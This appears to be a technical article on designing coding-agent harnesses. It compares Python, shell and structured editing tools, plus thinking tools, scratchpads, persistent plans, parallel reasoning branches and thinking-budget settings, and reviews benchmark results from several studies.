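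    if "from shop.tax import get_rate" in text:
        path.write_text(re.sub(r"\bget_rate\b", "tax_rate", text))
        changed.append(str(path))

if len(changed) == 12:
    subprocess.run(["pytest", "-q"])
else:
    print("Expected 12 files, changed", changed)
```

The loop replaces twelve rounds of reading and editing. Its `if` checks whether a file uses the tax function or the currency one, which an agent with structured tools would have to work out from what it reads. The variable `changed` stores a list that would otherwise be in the context, and the last conditional either runs the tests or reports a problem. The model writes these rules once, and the interpreter applies them without calling the model again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the history is resent each time, the model reads about 350,000 tokens in total in the 26-step version and 6,000 in the three-step version.

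However, a program can only apply rules the agent thought of before seeing the results. Suppose one of the twelve files also uses the string `"get_rate"` as a key in old customer records. The program would rename the key along with the function calls, and the tests might not catch it. An agent that had just read the file could notice the key and leave it alone. Code therefore works well for repetitive decisions the agent can state in advance, but a decision that depends on understanding an unexpected result still needs a separate step.

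Tool calls, shell commands and Python code differ more in what they encourage an agent to do than in what they allow it to do. Like Python, the shell has loops and conditionals, and an agent with only a shell can write and run a Python script.

### CodeAct's gains in 2024

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed CodeAct, a method that uses Python as the common format for all of an agent's actions. Earlier projects had used model-written code to control robots and game characters, but mostly with a fixed set of commands and little ability to adjust to feedback. In CodeAct, the model writes some Python, sees the output or error, and writes more. Wang and colleagues expected this to help because models see a great deal of code in training, Python already has packages for most purposes, and the agent can learn from its error messages what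 went wrong. They also expected loops and variables to let one action replace several tool calls.

Wang and colleagues tested 17 models, from small open ones to GPT-4. In one experiment, they used questions from the API-Bank benchmark that each needed only a single tool call, so that Python would gain no advantage from loops. Most models still did as well, or nearly as well, with Python as with JSON or a fixed text format, and some did better. Llama-2-70B, for instance, was correct 35.6% of the time with Python and 14.3% with JSON. The commercial models handled JSON much better than the open ones did, and the researchers suspected that the companies had trained their models on it.

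For the main experiment, they wrote 82 tasks that typically need several calls to several tools, in areas such as web browsing, finance and travel planning. The models were given no worked examples and had up to ten turns per task. The table gives success rates for some of the models, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% (5.5) | 52.4% (7.6) | 53.7% (7.7) |
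| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% (6.6) | 56.1% (7.6) | 45.1% (8.0) |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% (7.2) | 39.0% (8.3) | 29.3% (8.5) |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 51.2% (7.0) | 26.8% (8.8) | 20.7% (9.2) |
| Claude Instant 1 | 20.7% (8.8) | 31.7% (8.6) | 24.4% (8.9) |
| Lemur-70B | 13.4% (9.1) | 15.9% (9.3) | 12.2% (9.4) |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.0% (9.1) | 3.7% (9.8) | 3.7% (9.8) |

Python had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. The newer GPT-4, the best model in the test, completed 17 more of the 82 tasks with Python than with its next-best format, a gain of about 20 percentage points. It also needed almost 30% fewer turns. The common summary that CodeAct raises success by up to 20 points with up to 30% fewer actions comes from these figures, although the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 gained slightly more, about 24 points. Only commercial models made large gains, and most of the open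 models could hardly do the tasks in any format.

The saving in turns comes partly from the higher success rate. A run ended early only if the model submitted a correct answer, so every failure used all ten turns, which raised the average for formats with more failures. Counting only successful runs removes this effect. For the newer GPT-4, those runs must have taken about 4.0 turns with Python and 5.7 with text, so Python did save turns, even though it also succeeded on more tasks.

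The ten-turn limit may also have inflated the gain in success. An agent that has to call a tool separately for each of eight flights can run out of turns even if its plan is correct, while an agent that can write a loop avoids this by making all the calls in one turn. Coding agents usually have much higher limits, so this advantage should matter less for them. None of the 82 tasks involved repairing a repository, and none of the alternatives to Python included a shell.

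### Tools designed for a model

SWE-agent, a harness from the same year, took the opposite approach and gave the model special commands for reading and editing files, which its developers called an agent-computer interface. Ordinary shell commands often give an agent little information about what happened. If `sed` finds nothing to replace, it finishes without an error, so an agent may believe it has fixed a bug when the file is unchanged. A purpose-built editing tool can report that the text was missing, or that it occurred twice and the agent has to be more specific.

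*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that, in a test by SWE-agent's developers, SWE-agent resolved 10.7 percentage points more of SWE-bench than an agent with only a plain shell. It also notes that mini-SWE-agent, a later harness of about 100 lines that offers only a shell, has scored above 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The later score shows that a strong model can do well without SWE-agent's special commands, but it does not show that they were useless in 2024, because models had improved in the meantime.

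Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CODESTRUCT* that most editing tools treat a program as plain text, although it consists of named functions and classes. To delete a function, an agent typically has to read a few hundred lines, then reproduce the whole function exactly so the tool can find it. One changed space makes the edit fail. CodeStruct takes the idea of purpose-built tools further by letting the agent refer to a function by name, as in `file.py::ClassName::method`. One tool returns the complete function, and another inserts, replaces or removes it, rejecting any edit that would leave a syntax error. In one of their examples, the agent reads about 50 lines instead of 300 and specifies the deletion in two lines instead of 44.

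Kim and colleagues compared CodeStruct with text-based tools on SWE-bench Verified, using six models. CodeStruct raised the resolve rate of the stronger models by 1.2 to 5.0 percentage points and usually cut their token use by 12% to 38%. The smaller gains are only about six tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. GPT-5-nano, which the text-based tools had seriously hindered, resolved 20.8 percentage points more tasks with CodeStruct, and the share of its runs that ended without any change to the code fell from 46.6% to 7.2%. It also used more computation, because it kept working on tasks where it would previously have failed early.

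### Six tool designs with the same capabilities

New tools often give an agent new abilities as well as a new format, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to keep the abilities constant. Their baseline agent had only a shell. Another also had simple tools for searching, viewing, replacing text and creating files, all things it could already do through the shell. A third could act only by writing Python. The remaining designs added to the shell a search tool that accepts plain-language requests, a tool for tracking hypotheses, or a scratchpad. The hypothesis tool and the scratchpad had little effect.

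One study compared six designs on 65 issues from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark designed to limit the chance that models have seen the answers. Three models each attempted every issue ten times with each design, for a total of 11,700 trajectories. For any one model, the resolve rate was similar across the six designs, but the number of steps and the consistency of the results differed.

| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
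|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps, shell only | 77 | 65 | 80 |
| Average steps, Python only | 46 | 47 | 55 |
| Five successes in five runs, shell only | 4.6% | 29.0% | 29.6% |
| Five successes in five runs, shell plus simple tools | 10.6% | 30.4% | 31.3% |
| Five successes in five runs, Python only | 1.6% | 26.5% | 28.3% |

Xu and colleagues summarize the savings from Python as 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. The averages in the table correspond to 40%, 28% and 31% fewer steps, so 41.6% is better read as the best result than as a typical one. The savings came from doing more in each step. With Python, Qwen and Kimi received about as much total output from the environment as with the shell, but in fewer, larger pieces, so the harness re-sent the history less often. Of the 100 Python actions that Xu and colleagues inspected, 97 did things that shell agents could also do, and the other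 three were too broken to interpret.

The Python agents had about a third fewer opportunities to think between actions than the shell agents, yet they resolved about as many issues. Many of the shell agents' pauses to think therefore seem to have been unnecessary. However, the Python agents read slightly fewer of the files that Xu and colleagues found successful runs tended to read under every design. For all three models, the share of these files read was two to five percentage points lower with Python than with the shell.

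A larger action can sometimes bring feedback sooner, though, if the program includes its own check. With only a shell, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often rewrote the same file several times in a row before running it. When it could use Python, it tended to make a change and test it in the same action, and its total output fell from about 27,000 tokens per run to 18,000.

### Why simple tools made results more consistent

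The consistency figures measure how often an agent would succeed on every one of several attempts. If it solves an issue in $c$ of $n$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs picked from them are all successes is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which Xu and colleagues average over all the issues. This is a demanding measure. An issue solved in eight of ten runs scores only $56/252$, or 22%, for $k=5$. A user who gives an agent one attempt at a task might care more about the ordinary resolve rate, but consistency matters to anyone who wants to rely on an agent for the same kind of work every day.

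The simple tools improved consistency for all three models, and by far the most for Qwen, the weakest. For $k=9$, Qwen's score rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. When Xu and colleagues increased the runs per issue from 10 to 30, the improvement for $k=5$ was about as large, so it was not due to chance in the original sample.

Python had the opposite effect on Qwen, whose score for $k=9$ fell from 2.0% to 0.2%. With 65 issues and ten runs each, 0.2% means that it solved one issue nine times and no issue all ten times. Kimi and Sonnet lost at most about two and a half points on any consistency measure. Averages therefore don't show an important risk for weaker models. With Python, Qwen resolved a similar share of issues at a much lower cost, but there were almost no issues that a user could count on it to solve.

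Mistakes in carrying out actions probably explain part of Qwen's trouble. With only a shell, it made about 3.1 per run, compared with about 0.4 for Kimi and 0.5 for Sonnet. The simple tools cut its broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Wrong file or directory names rose from 0.52 to 0.97, perhaps because the tools reported errors that the shell did not. Xu and colleagues did not directly test whether fewer mistakes caused the greater consistency, but that is the obvious explanation. An agent that breaks a file in one run and not in another will get different results even if it understands the bug equally well both times.

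The stronger models had less to gain from separate tools and used more input tokens with them. Sonnet already combined about 1.5 operations in each shell command, so with separate tools it had to split up work it would have done at once. Its steps rose by 8%, and both its input tokens and Kimi's rose by 20%. Qwen combined only about 1.15 operations per command, so it had little to split up, and its steps fell by a third as it spent less time repairing its own mistakes.

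In further tests, Python saved the most steps on tasks that added a feature, about 40 per run with Qwen and about 25 with Kimi. On bugs whose reports included a full error trace, it saved only 7 with Qwen and 9 with Kimi, and Qwen used slightly more tokens. This roughly fits the idea that code helps most when the steps to take are already clear, although an error trace also reduces the searching needed, which leaves fewer steps to save.

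### When a shell alone is enough

Fan and colleagues found much larger effects on success. They kept the agent's loop fixed and varied how the harness handled planning, actions and long histories. They tested four models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with up to 300 steps per task. The full design has 176 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. To compare actions, they gave the agent either a shell alone or a shell plus seven tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and fetching web pages. In both cases, the harness had the agent maintain a plan and shortened old history to fit a 128,000-token limit.

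| Model | SWE-bench Verified: all tools | SWE-bench Verified: shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1: all tools | Terminal-Bench 2.1: shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 10.2% ($0.03) | 13.5% ($0.14) | 3.4% ($0.02) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 42.4% ($0.35) | 28.1% ($0.28) | 23.6% ($0.41) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 69.4% ($1.11) | 44.9% ($2.43) | 50.6% ($1.70) |
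| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 45.4% ($1.72) | 37.1% ($2.22) | 43.8% ($2.75) |

The amounts in brackets are the average cost per task. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the tools greatly lowered the smallest Nemotron model's score and slightly raised the largest one's, at about half the cost. Mistral-Medium-3.5 had the highest score of all with the tools and lost 23 points without them. These three differences were statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks, only the smallest model's loss was significant.

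The smallest model failed because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. It had apparently learned to use such tools in training, and it did not switch to shell commands when they were missing. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such a call, and the average run length fell from 71 steps to 15. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well it could have fixed the bugs. A harness that replied with a list of the available tools might have recovered some of these runs.

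Nemotron-3 550B could write its actions as shell commands, and it did more with each one. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 32% fewer calls without the tools than with them. Its largest edit in a typical run grew from 18 lines to 54, and the number of times it returned to an already edited file fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task. With the editing tool, it had been making many small changes and then correcting them.

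Mistral's results depended on the kind of work. With all the tools available, it used the shell for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench Verified, where it more often used the tools for reading, searching and editing. Without those tools, 32.8% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% when it had them. On Terminal-Bench, it solved six more tasks without the tools, although a difference of that size could be due to chance.

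A model's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs special tools. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is close in size to the smallest Nemotron model, in both mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code. It resolved 71.5% and 70.3% of 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks in two runs with only a shell, and 69.7% with Claude Code's full set of tools. The two small models responded quite differently to losing their tools, and what each practiced in training seems a more likely reason than its size.

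The file-editing tools in Fan and colleagues' comparison also check the code after each change and warn the agent about undefined names and syntax errors. Removing the tools removed these checks too, so some of the losses may be due to missing warnings rather than to the form of the actions. Fan and colleagues also ran each task only once in each setting.

### Restricting Claude Code and Codex

The models in commercial coding agents can usually handle any of these forms. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5. One version kept all its tools. Another could edit only through the shell but kept its tools for reading and searching. The last had a single tool that ran Python or shell code and kept variables between calls. They tested the agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench and 93 computational tasks, such as cleaning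 a dataset or finding a numerical solution, and ran each task three times.

In every comparison, the code-only agents' success rates were within three percentage points of the cheapest alternative's, and none of the differences was significant. On the computing tasks, the code-only version of Claude Code cost 24.6% less than the cheapest alternative, while Codex's saving of 6.7% was not significant. On the repository tasks, Codex saved 19.9%, but Claude Code cost 14.4% more, although this increase could also be due to chance.

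With code only, Codex saved money by combining several operations into one script and making the script print less. It still called its model about 18 times per repository task, as it did with its usual tools. With those tools, its longest outputs reached the harness's limit of about 40,000 characters, whereas with code only, 99% of outputs were shorter than about 17,000. Shorter outputs also make every later step cheaper.

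Claude Code had to turn each edit into a Python script that found and replaced the text, and its output rose by 40%. The extra output grew with the amount of text it had to edit. But most of the extra cost came from tasks it failed. Yang and colleagues found that the extra cost was 4.1% on tasks that all three versions usually solved. A code-only agent that gets stuck on a hard repository task can apparently cost more than one with an editing tool.

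The Codex results carry a caveat because Codex CLI has no setting that disables its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues told the model in the prompt not to use it. The model almost always followed this instruction. They also found that shell-only editing was slightly more expensive for Codex than its normal tools on repository tasks, so removing tools does not guarantee a saving.

Liu and Han went further and removed either the editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, this time with Claude Opus 5 and the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that take human developers the longest. The unmodified agent solved 36, 35 and 35 tasks in three runs. Without the editing tools, it solved 36 and 37 in two runs. Without the shell, it still solved 34 in a single run, even though it could no longer run the program or its tests. It also used about 10,000 reasoning tokens in a typical run, almost twice as many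 as the unmodified agent. It seems to have worked out in its reasoning what it would otherwise have checked by running the code. A single run of 45 tasks could easily miss a difference of several points, but the result fits the DeskCheck example in which an agent found a fault by reasoning about a situation it could not test.

### Which form to give an agent

CodeAct's large gains in success have not carried over to repository work with newer models. Xu and colleagues found similar resolve rates with Python and a shell, and Yang and colleagues found no significant change in success when they replaced all of an agent's tools with code. The remaining benefit is mainly fewer steps and often lower cost. Different baselines probably explain much of this change. The 2024 CodeAct experiment compared Python with formats in which each action called one tool, while the newer studies compared it with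 agents that had a shell and could already combine operations. The original experiment's ten-turn limit also favored Python. Neither of the newer studies repeated CodeAct's tasks, so code may still raise success when an agent without a shell has to apply several unfamiliar tools to many inputs.

For a strong model, a shell is a sensible starting point because the harness can describe it in few words, which saves tokens at every step. Liu and Han measured about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. Across four models, success rates in the two harnesses differed by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. However, a small harness doesn't always use fewer tokens overall. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps, than in Claude Code, where it took 104.

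Python is worth adding for work that repeats the same operation many times, such as renaming across many files, or that produces more data than the agent needs to read. The program should stop and report when something unexpected happens, as the renaming script does if it finds the wrong number of files. The evidence for large savings is weaker for debugging. Each result may change the agent's idea of the problem, so there is more reason to let the model see it before choosing the next action.

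A weaker model should usually have a simple editing tool as well, especially if it often breaks files or writes commands that fail. Mistral-Medium-3.5 shows that a model with a high benchmark score may still need one. A builder can get a good indication of whether a model needs the tool by giving it both a shell and structured tools and checking which it uses on the intended work. Running a few dozen tasks with only the shell is a better test, because runs that call missing tools or end without any edits are easy to spot in the logs.

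## Giving the agent a thinking tool, a scratchpad or a plan

Besides tools that read or change the repository, builders give agents tools that only get the model to write something down. A thinking tool logs the text the model passes to it and does nothing else. A scratchpad or hypothesis tracker stores notes. A persistent plan is a to-do list that the harness shows the model again at every step.

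In the `page_count` example, after the test of the empty list fails, the calls might look like this:

```
think("An empty list still needs one page, so I need a minimum of 1.")
-> logged

track_hypothesis("The old formula handled empty lists by accident", 0.8)
-> [open] The old formula handled empty lists by accident (0.8)

update_plan([
  {"task": "Correct the rounding",          "status": "completed"},
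  {"task": "Keep one page for empty lists", "status": "in_progress"},
  {"task": "Rerun the tests",               "status": "pending"}])
-> plan saved; the harness repeats it before every later step
```

None of these calls accesses the repository or gives the model new information. A call to the thinking tool adds the model's own words to the context, almost as a ReAct thought does, so it can help only if the model would otherwise have skipped that reasoning. It can also require an extra model call, because the harness has to return a result before the model continues. An advantage of the plan over the other two is that its current version stays near the end of the context, however long the history gets.

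### The think tool

In March 2025, Anthropic described a "think" tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model already had native thinking, which Anthropic calls extended thinking, but only used it before starting its response. The tool let the model choose when to stop between tool calls and consider whether it had the information it needed to continue.

The largest gain was in customer service rather than programming. In τ-bench, an agent talks to simulated customers, follows a company's policies, and looks up or changes records in a database. On the airline tasks, Claude's success rate was 0.370 with neither the tool nor extended thinking. It rose to 0.570 with the tool and an optimized prompt, which gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without the examples, the tool still improved on the baseline, but it did only about as well as extended thinking and well below 0.570, so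 much of the 20-point gain depended on the examples. Anthropic did not report a test of the examples without the tool, so we can't tell whether the model needed the tool to benefit from them. On the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler, the tool alone raised success from 0.783 to 0.812.

On SWE-bench, the tool improved performance by 1.6% on average. Anthropic compared 30 samples with the tool to 144 without it, using Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both groups vary equally. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($t(38.89) = 6.71$, $p < .001$).

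The gain is still small. If each sample was a full run of the benchmark and 1.6% means percentage points, the tool resolved about eight more tasks out of 500. Anthropic also reports an effect size of $d = 1.47$, which is the difference divided by the standard deviation. That implies a standard deviation between runs of about $1.6/1.47 \approx 1.1$ points. A builder who ran the benchmark once with the tool and once without it would then see a lower score with the tool about one time in seven.

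The difference between the airline tasks and SWE-bench probably comes from how the agent learns of its mistakes. An airline agent has to check each action against a long written policy, and the database won't show that a refund broke the rules, whereas a coding agent can find mistakes by running the tests. Anthropic recommended the tool for following detailed policies, analyzing the results of earlier calls, and making sequences of decisions in which mistakes are costly. It found no improvement when the agent needed only one call or several parallel ones, or when it had few constraints to follow.

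Anthropic later added a note to the same page recommending extended thinking over a dedicated think tool in most cases. Its stated reason is that extended thinking has improved and provides similar benefits with better integration and performance, but it gives no figures. The advice is plausible because the models announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (May 2025) could alternate between extended thinking and tool use, which was what the think tool had been for.

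### Scratchpads and hypothesis trackers

Two of the six tool designs that Xu and colleagues compared added a scratchpad or a hypothesis tracker to the shell. The scratchpad accepted any text and returned a confirmation. The tracker recorded a possible explanation of the bug and a confidence level, and the agent could later mark the explanation as validated or invalidated. The researchers hoped the tracker would encourage agents to consider several explanations instead of pursuing the first one.

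Neither changed the resolve rate much, and the consistency figures, in percent, also stayed close to those for the shell alone.

| | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Five successes in five runs* | | | |
| Shell only | 4.6 | 29.0 | 29.6 |
| Shell and hypothesis tracker | 4.0 | 28.2 | 31.5 |
| Shell and scratchpad | 2.9 | 26.8 | 27.9 |
| *Nine successes in nine runs* | | | |
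| Shell only | 2.0 | 26.6 | 25.2 |
| Shell and hypothesis tracker | 3.1 | 26.5 | 27.1 |
| Shell and scratchpad | 1.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

The scratchpad made all three models slightly less consistent, by at most 2.2 points. The tracker made Claude about two points more consistent and had no clear effect on the others. With 65 issues, each issue that an agent solves every time adds 1.5 points, so these differences are one or two issues at most.

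To learn why the scratchpad did so little, Xu and colleagues compared its entries with the reasoning the same model wrote with only a shell. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many word sequences two texts share. Many entries scored above 0.6, which is high for texts written in separate runs. The models were mostly writing in the scratchpad what they would have written anyway. BLEU measures only wording, so it can't show whether repeating a conclusion at the right moment was useful, but the consistency figures suggest it was not.

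The tracker failed for a different reason. The models hardly used it as intended, and it did not lead them to think of rival explanations. In most runs, they either never called it or recorded a single hypothesis. They called it mainly near the beginning, to write down their first idea, and near the end, to update that idea's status.

Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to simple text tools like these, which don't retrieve anything or make the agent follow a different procedure. They did not test a harness that enforces a procedure, for instance by blocking edits until the agent has recorded two explanations and a way to distinguish them. Their sample is also too small to rule out a gain of 1.6 points, so the results do not contradict Anthropic's.

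### A plan shown at every step

In the harness they used to compare tools, Fan and colleagues also switched a persistent plan on and off. For any task of about three steps or more, they told the agent to write a plan as its first action. It had to keep exactly one item in progress, mark items as completed when they were done, and resend the whole list with every change. The harness showed the model the current list before each step as a reminder. To switch planning off, they removed the tool, the instructions and the reminders. The agent could still plan in its own reasoning, so the experiment measures the effect of the list rather than of planning in general.

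The table gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, first without the plan and then with it.

| Model | Resolve rate | Cost per task | Runs ending without an edit | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 68.6% → 27.8% | 5 → 40 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 15.6% → 24.4% | 27 → 33 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 1.4% → 2.4% | 108 → 74 |
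| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 2.0% → 1.2% | 68 → 53 |

Only the smallest model's gain in success rate was statistically significant. None of the changes on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was significant, including the same model's rise from 9.0% to 13.5%. Fan and colleagues tested the success rates for significance but not the costs.

Without the plan, half of the smallest model's runs ended within about five steps, and most ended while it was still looking for the relevant code. The plan kept the model working longer, but there is no sign that it improved the work. Of the runs in which the model edited the code, 43% resolved the task without the plan and 35% with it. The additional runs that reached an edit were probably on harder tasks, so this drop does not mean that the plan did harm. The results do suggest that the plan helped mainly by keeping the model from stopping early.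 An instruction to keep going until the problem is solved, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-4.1, might have had a similar effect without a list to maintain. Fan and colleagues did not make that comparison.

For the two strongest models, the plan reduced the cost per task by 30% and 32%. Fan and colleagues labelled each step by its purpose and found that most of the steps saved were checks the agent would have run after editing the code. Perhaps an agent is more likely to stop once it has completed every item on its list. The researchers call the missing checks redundant, and the small changes in success mostly support this. However, both models resolved slightly fewer tasks with the plan on both benchmarks, 15 fewer in total over 1,178 attempts. That could easily be chance, but a builder who cares more about correctness than cost should repeat the test before adopting the plan.

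The 120B model got neither benefit on SWE-bench Verified. With the plan, more of its runs ended without an edit, and its cost rose by about a third. On Terminal-Bench, the plan left its success rate unchanged but cut its cost by 26%. The effect of a plan seems to depend on whether a model tends to stop too early or too late on that type of work, which is hard to predict from the model's size.

Fan and colleagues tested only one plan design, again with a single run per task. Their strongest models resolved less than 70% of a benchmark on which leading models now score about 95%. It is unknown whether a plan would still cut a leading model's cost by 30%.

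### Fixed stages and lessons from earlier tasks

A to-do list lets the agent choose its own items. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed set of stages instead, as a control in a study of memory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to divide its work into analyzing the problem, reproducing the bug, editing the code and verifying the fix. Each time it moved to a new stage, it wrote down an objective and some keywords. In the full system, the harness used this description to find a lesson the agent had learned in the same stage of an earlier task.

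On SWE-bench Verified, the plain agent resolved 52.2% of tasks, the agent with stages but no memory resolved 53.2%, and the full system resolved 56.1%. The plain agent's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, so the one-point gain from the stages could easily be noise. Shen and colleagues take the small gain as a sign that current models already plan well without being told to.

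The lessons probably helped more because they gave the agent information that was not in the task. In one case, `x * Poly(x)` gave the wrong kind of result in the mathematics library SymPy, although `Poly(x) * x` worked. The plain agent searched the general multiplication code and failed. With memory, the agent retrieved a lesson from an earlier task that a reflected operator method may be missing when `a * b` works and `b * a` fails. (Python calls this method on the right-hand object if the left-hand one can't do the multiplication.) The agent then found and fixed the bug.

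The benefit also grew as lessons accumulated. In a run that Shen and colleagues examined in detail, the agent with memory did slightly worse than the plain agent over the first 200 tasks. It then resolved 3, 9 and 10 more tasks than the plain agent in the next three groups of 100. If the stages themselves had produced the gain, it should have appeared from the start.

It is less clear how well the lessons would transfer. SWE-bench Verified has only 12 projects, so an agent often returns to a library it has already worked on. An agent that moves between unrelated repositories may find fewer useful lessons. The gain from memory was also smaller for the strongest model in the study, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, at 2.3 points over the plain agent.

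### Reasoning while a tool runs

All these devices add text that the model has to write before it can take its next action. *Second Thought* avoids most of this delay with its parallel branches. The harness starts four branches of the same model when the main agent finishes a thought and begins to write its action. Each gets the full history and the new thought, along with a different instruction:

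- check the thought for assumptions that nobody has verified;
- recall constraints and facts from earlier in the run;
- rehearse what to do next for each likely result;
- suggest an alternative in case the current approach fails.

The branches write notes of up to 25 words, each of which must make sense by itself. For example, a branch might write a note to search by symbol name if a text search finds nothing. When the tool's result arrives, the harness stops the branches, discards any unfinished notes, and appends at most five finished notes from each branch to the result. The main agent reads them before its next thought. Because the notes are independent, stopping a branch loses only the note it was writing.

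The 3.3-point gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Pro amounts to five tasks out of 150 and was not statistically significant. Qwen3.6-Plus resolved one task fewer with the branches, and MiniMax-M3 resolved the same number. All three models took 6% to 11% fewer steps, and these reductions were significant. Success rates rose more on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 39.3% to 51.7% for Qwen3.6-Plus and from 49.4% to 59.6% for MiniMax-M3, and both gains were significant.

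In the ablation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the recall branch caused the largest loss, but it was only six tasks, too few to rank the branches reliably. Removing the rehearsal branch caused no loss of tasks, but the main agent wrote 10% more, presumably because it had to do that reasoning itself. Similarly, when the researchers replayed individual steps with the notes deleted from the context, the main agent's next thought grew from an average of 196 tokens to 317.

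Other variants changed what the branches could see and how much time they had.

| Variant | Tasks resolved, of 150 | Output tokens the agent waits for | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 73 | 23,800 | 56.2 |
| Longer thinking in the main agent | 74 | 54,500 | 58.5 |
| Second Thought | 78 | 20,300 | 52.8 |
| Branches do not see the latest thought | 74 | 23,900 | 52.6 |
| Branches start before the latest thought | 77 | 21,800 | 47.3 |
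| Agent waits for the branches to finish | 85 | up to 48,400 | 43.6 |

The agent did best when it waited for the branches to finish, although this gave up the advantage of reasoning during idle time. It resolved 11 more tasks than an agent made to think for longer, without using more tokens. The harness extended that agent's thinking crudely, by stopping the model from ending its thought until it had used a set number of tokens. Asking the model four specific questions seems to have been a better use of the tokens than asking it to continue. *Second Thought* reports no significance test for this comparison, so the 11-task difference is suggestive rather than conclusive.

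The main practical benefit of the standard version is speed. In a timed test on 50 tasks, the median time per task fell by 11%, from 257 to 229 seconds. But the API cost on SWE-bench Pro rose by 66% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 152% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 182% for MiniMax-M3, mainly because every branch reads the history. Keeping only the branch that suggests alternatives limited the increase to between 16% and 36%. The method also depends on slow tools. Only 29% of steps lasted long enough to produce any notes, so an agent that mostly reads files and runs short searches would get little from it.

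### When to add one

If a model already reasons between tool calls, a builder has little reason to add a thinking tool or a scratchpad. The model can write the same text in its native thinking, and an extra tool makes the prompt longer. A thinking tool still makes sense if the model can't think between calls, or if the builder has turned off native thinking to save money. Even then, examples of the required reasoning are likely to matter more than the tool, at least when the agent must follow a complicated policy.

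A persistent plan is worth trying if the agent's logs show that it often stops before editing anything, or that it keeps running checks long after its fix works. Changes in these behaviors are easier to measure than a change in the resolve rate. For the smallest Nemotron model, the share of runs without an edit fell by 41 percentage points, a drop large enough to detect with a few dozen tasks. Confirming a difference of one or two points in the resolve rate would take many full benchmark runs.

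For long issues with many requirements, a list can also help a strong model, provided the agent has to check its work against each item. Liu and colleagues describe an issue from the ProtonMail repository for which GPT-5.6-Luna, in mini-SWE-agent, changed only 15 of the 23 places changed in the developers' fix. Their DeskCheck system extracted eight requirements from the issue, checked the patch against each one and resolved the task. The agent's own to-do list might not have caught the omission, because an agent that overlooks a requirement will probably leave it off the list. DeskCheck reduces this risk by going back to the issue after the patch is written. Across the benchmark, the whole system added an average of $0.14 to the cost of each task.

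## Setting how much the model thinks at each step

A model with native thinking can reason between actions without a special tool, but the builder still has to decide how much reasoning to pay for. Providers bill thinking tokens as output, and an agent may think dozens of times in one task. The builder may be able to switch thinking on or off, set a token budget, choose an effort level, or use adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide at each step whether to think.

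### The controls that providers offer

Some of the strongest models no longer let developers turn thinking off. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud, lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 among the models that return an error if a request disables thinking, although Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still accept such requests. OpenAI lets developers set the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 to "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra rejects that value. According to Tinfoil, a company that hosts models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 always reason on its service. GLM-5.3 also ignores a common on/off parameter for thinking there, so an experimenter who relied on it could wrongly believe they had tested the model with thinking off.

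Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes token budgets, which work on Claude models up to the 4.6 generation. The minimum is 1,024 tokens. Anthropic suggests starting near that for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. The budget is a target, and the model may stop well short of it. With interleaved thinking, one budget covers all the thinking in the agent's turn, across every tool call. A budget of 16,000 tokens therefore averages about 670 per step in a 24-step run.

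Setting a budget does not guarantee that the model will think between actions. Claude Opus 4.6 interleaves only with adaptive thinking, not when the developer sets a budget. Claude Haiku 4.5 can't interleave, but Anthropic's API accepts the interleaving setting and ignores it without an error. When comparing agents on these models, it helps to check the logs to see where the thinking occurs.

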